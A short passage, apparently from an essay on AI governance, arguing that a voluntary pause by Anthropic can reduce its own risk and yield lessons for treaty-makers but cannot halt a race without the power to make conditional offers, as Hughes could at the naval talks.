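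A delay can still benefit the company that makes it. If Anthropic fixes a security flaw before it trains a more dangerous model, it avoids some risk even if no other company does the same. It may also learn how to pause a large project and what it loses by doing so, which would be useful to governments drafting a treaty. To stop a race, though, someone must be able to make a conditional offer. Hughes could promise to scrap American ships if Britain and Japan scrapped theirs. Amodei has no authority over other companies' data centres, so he cannot offer Beijing a limit on American compute.
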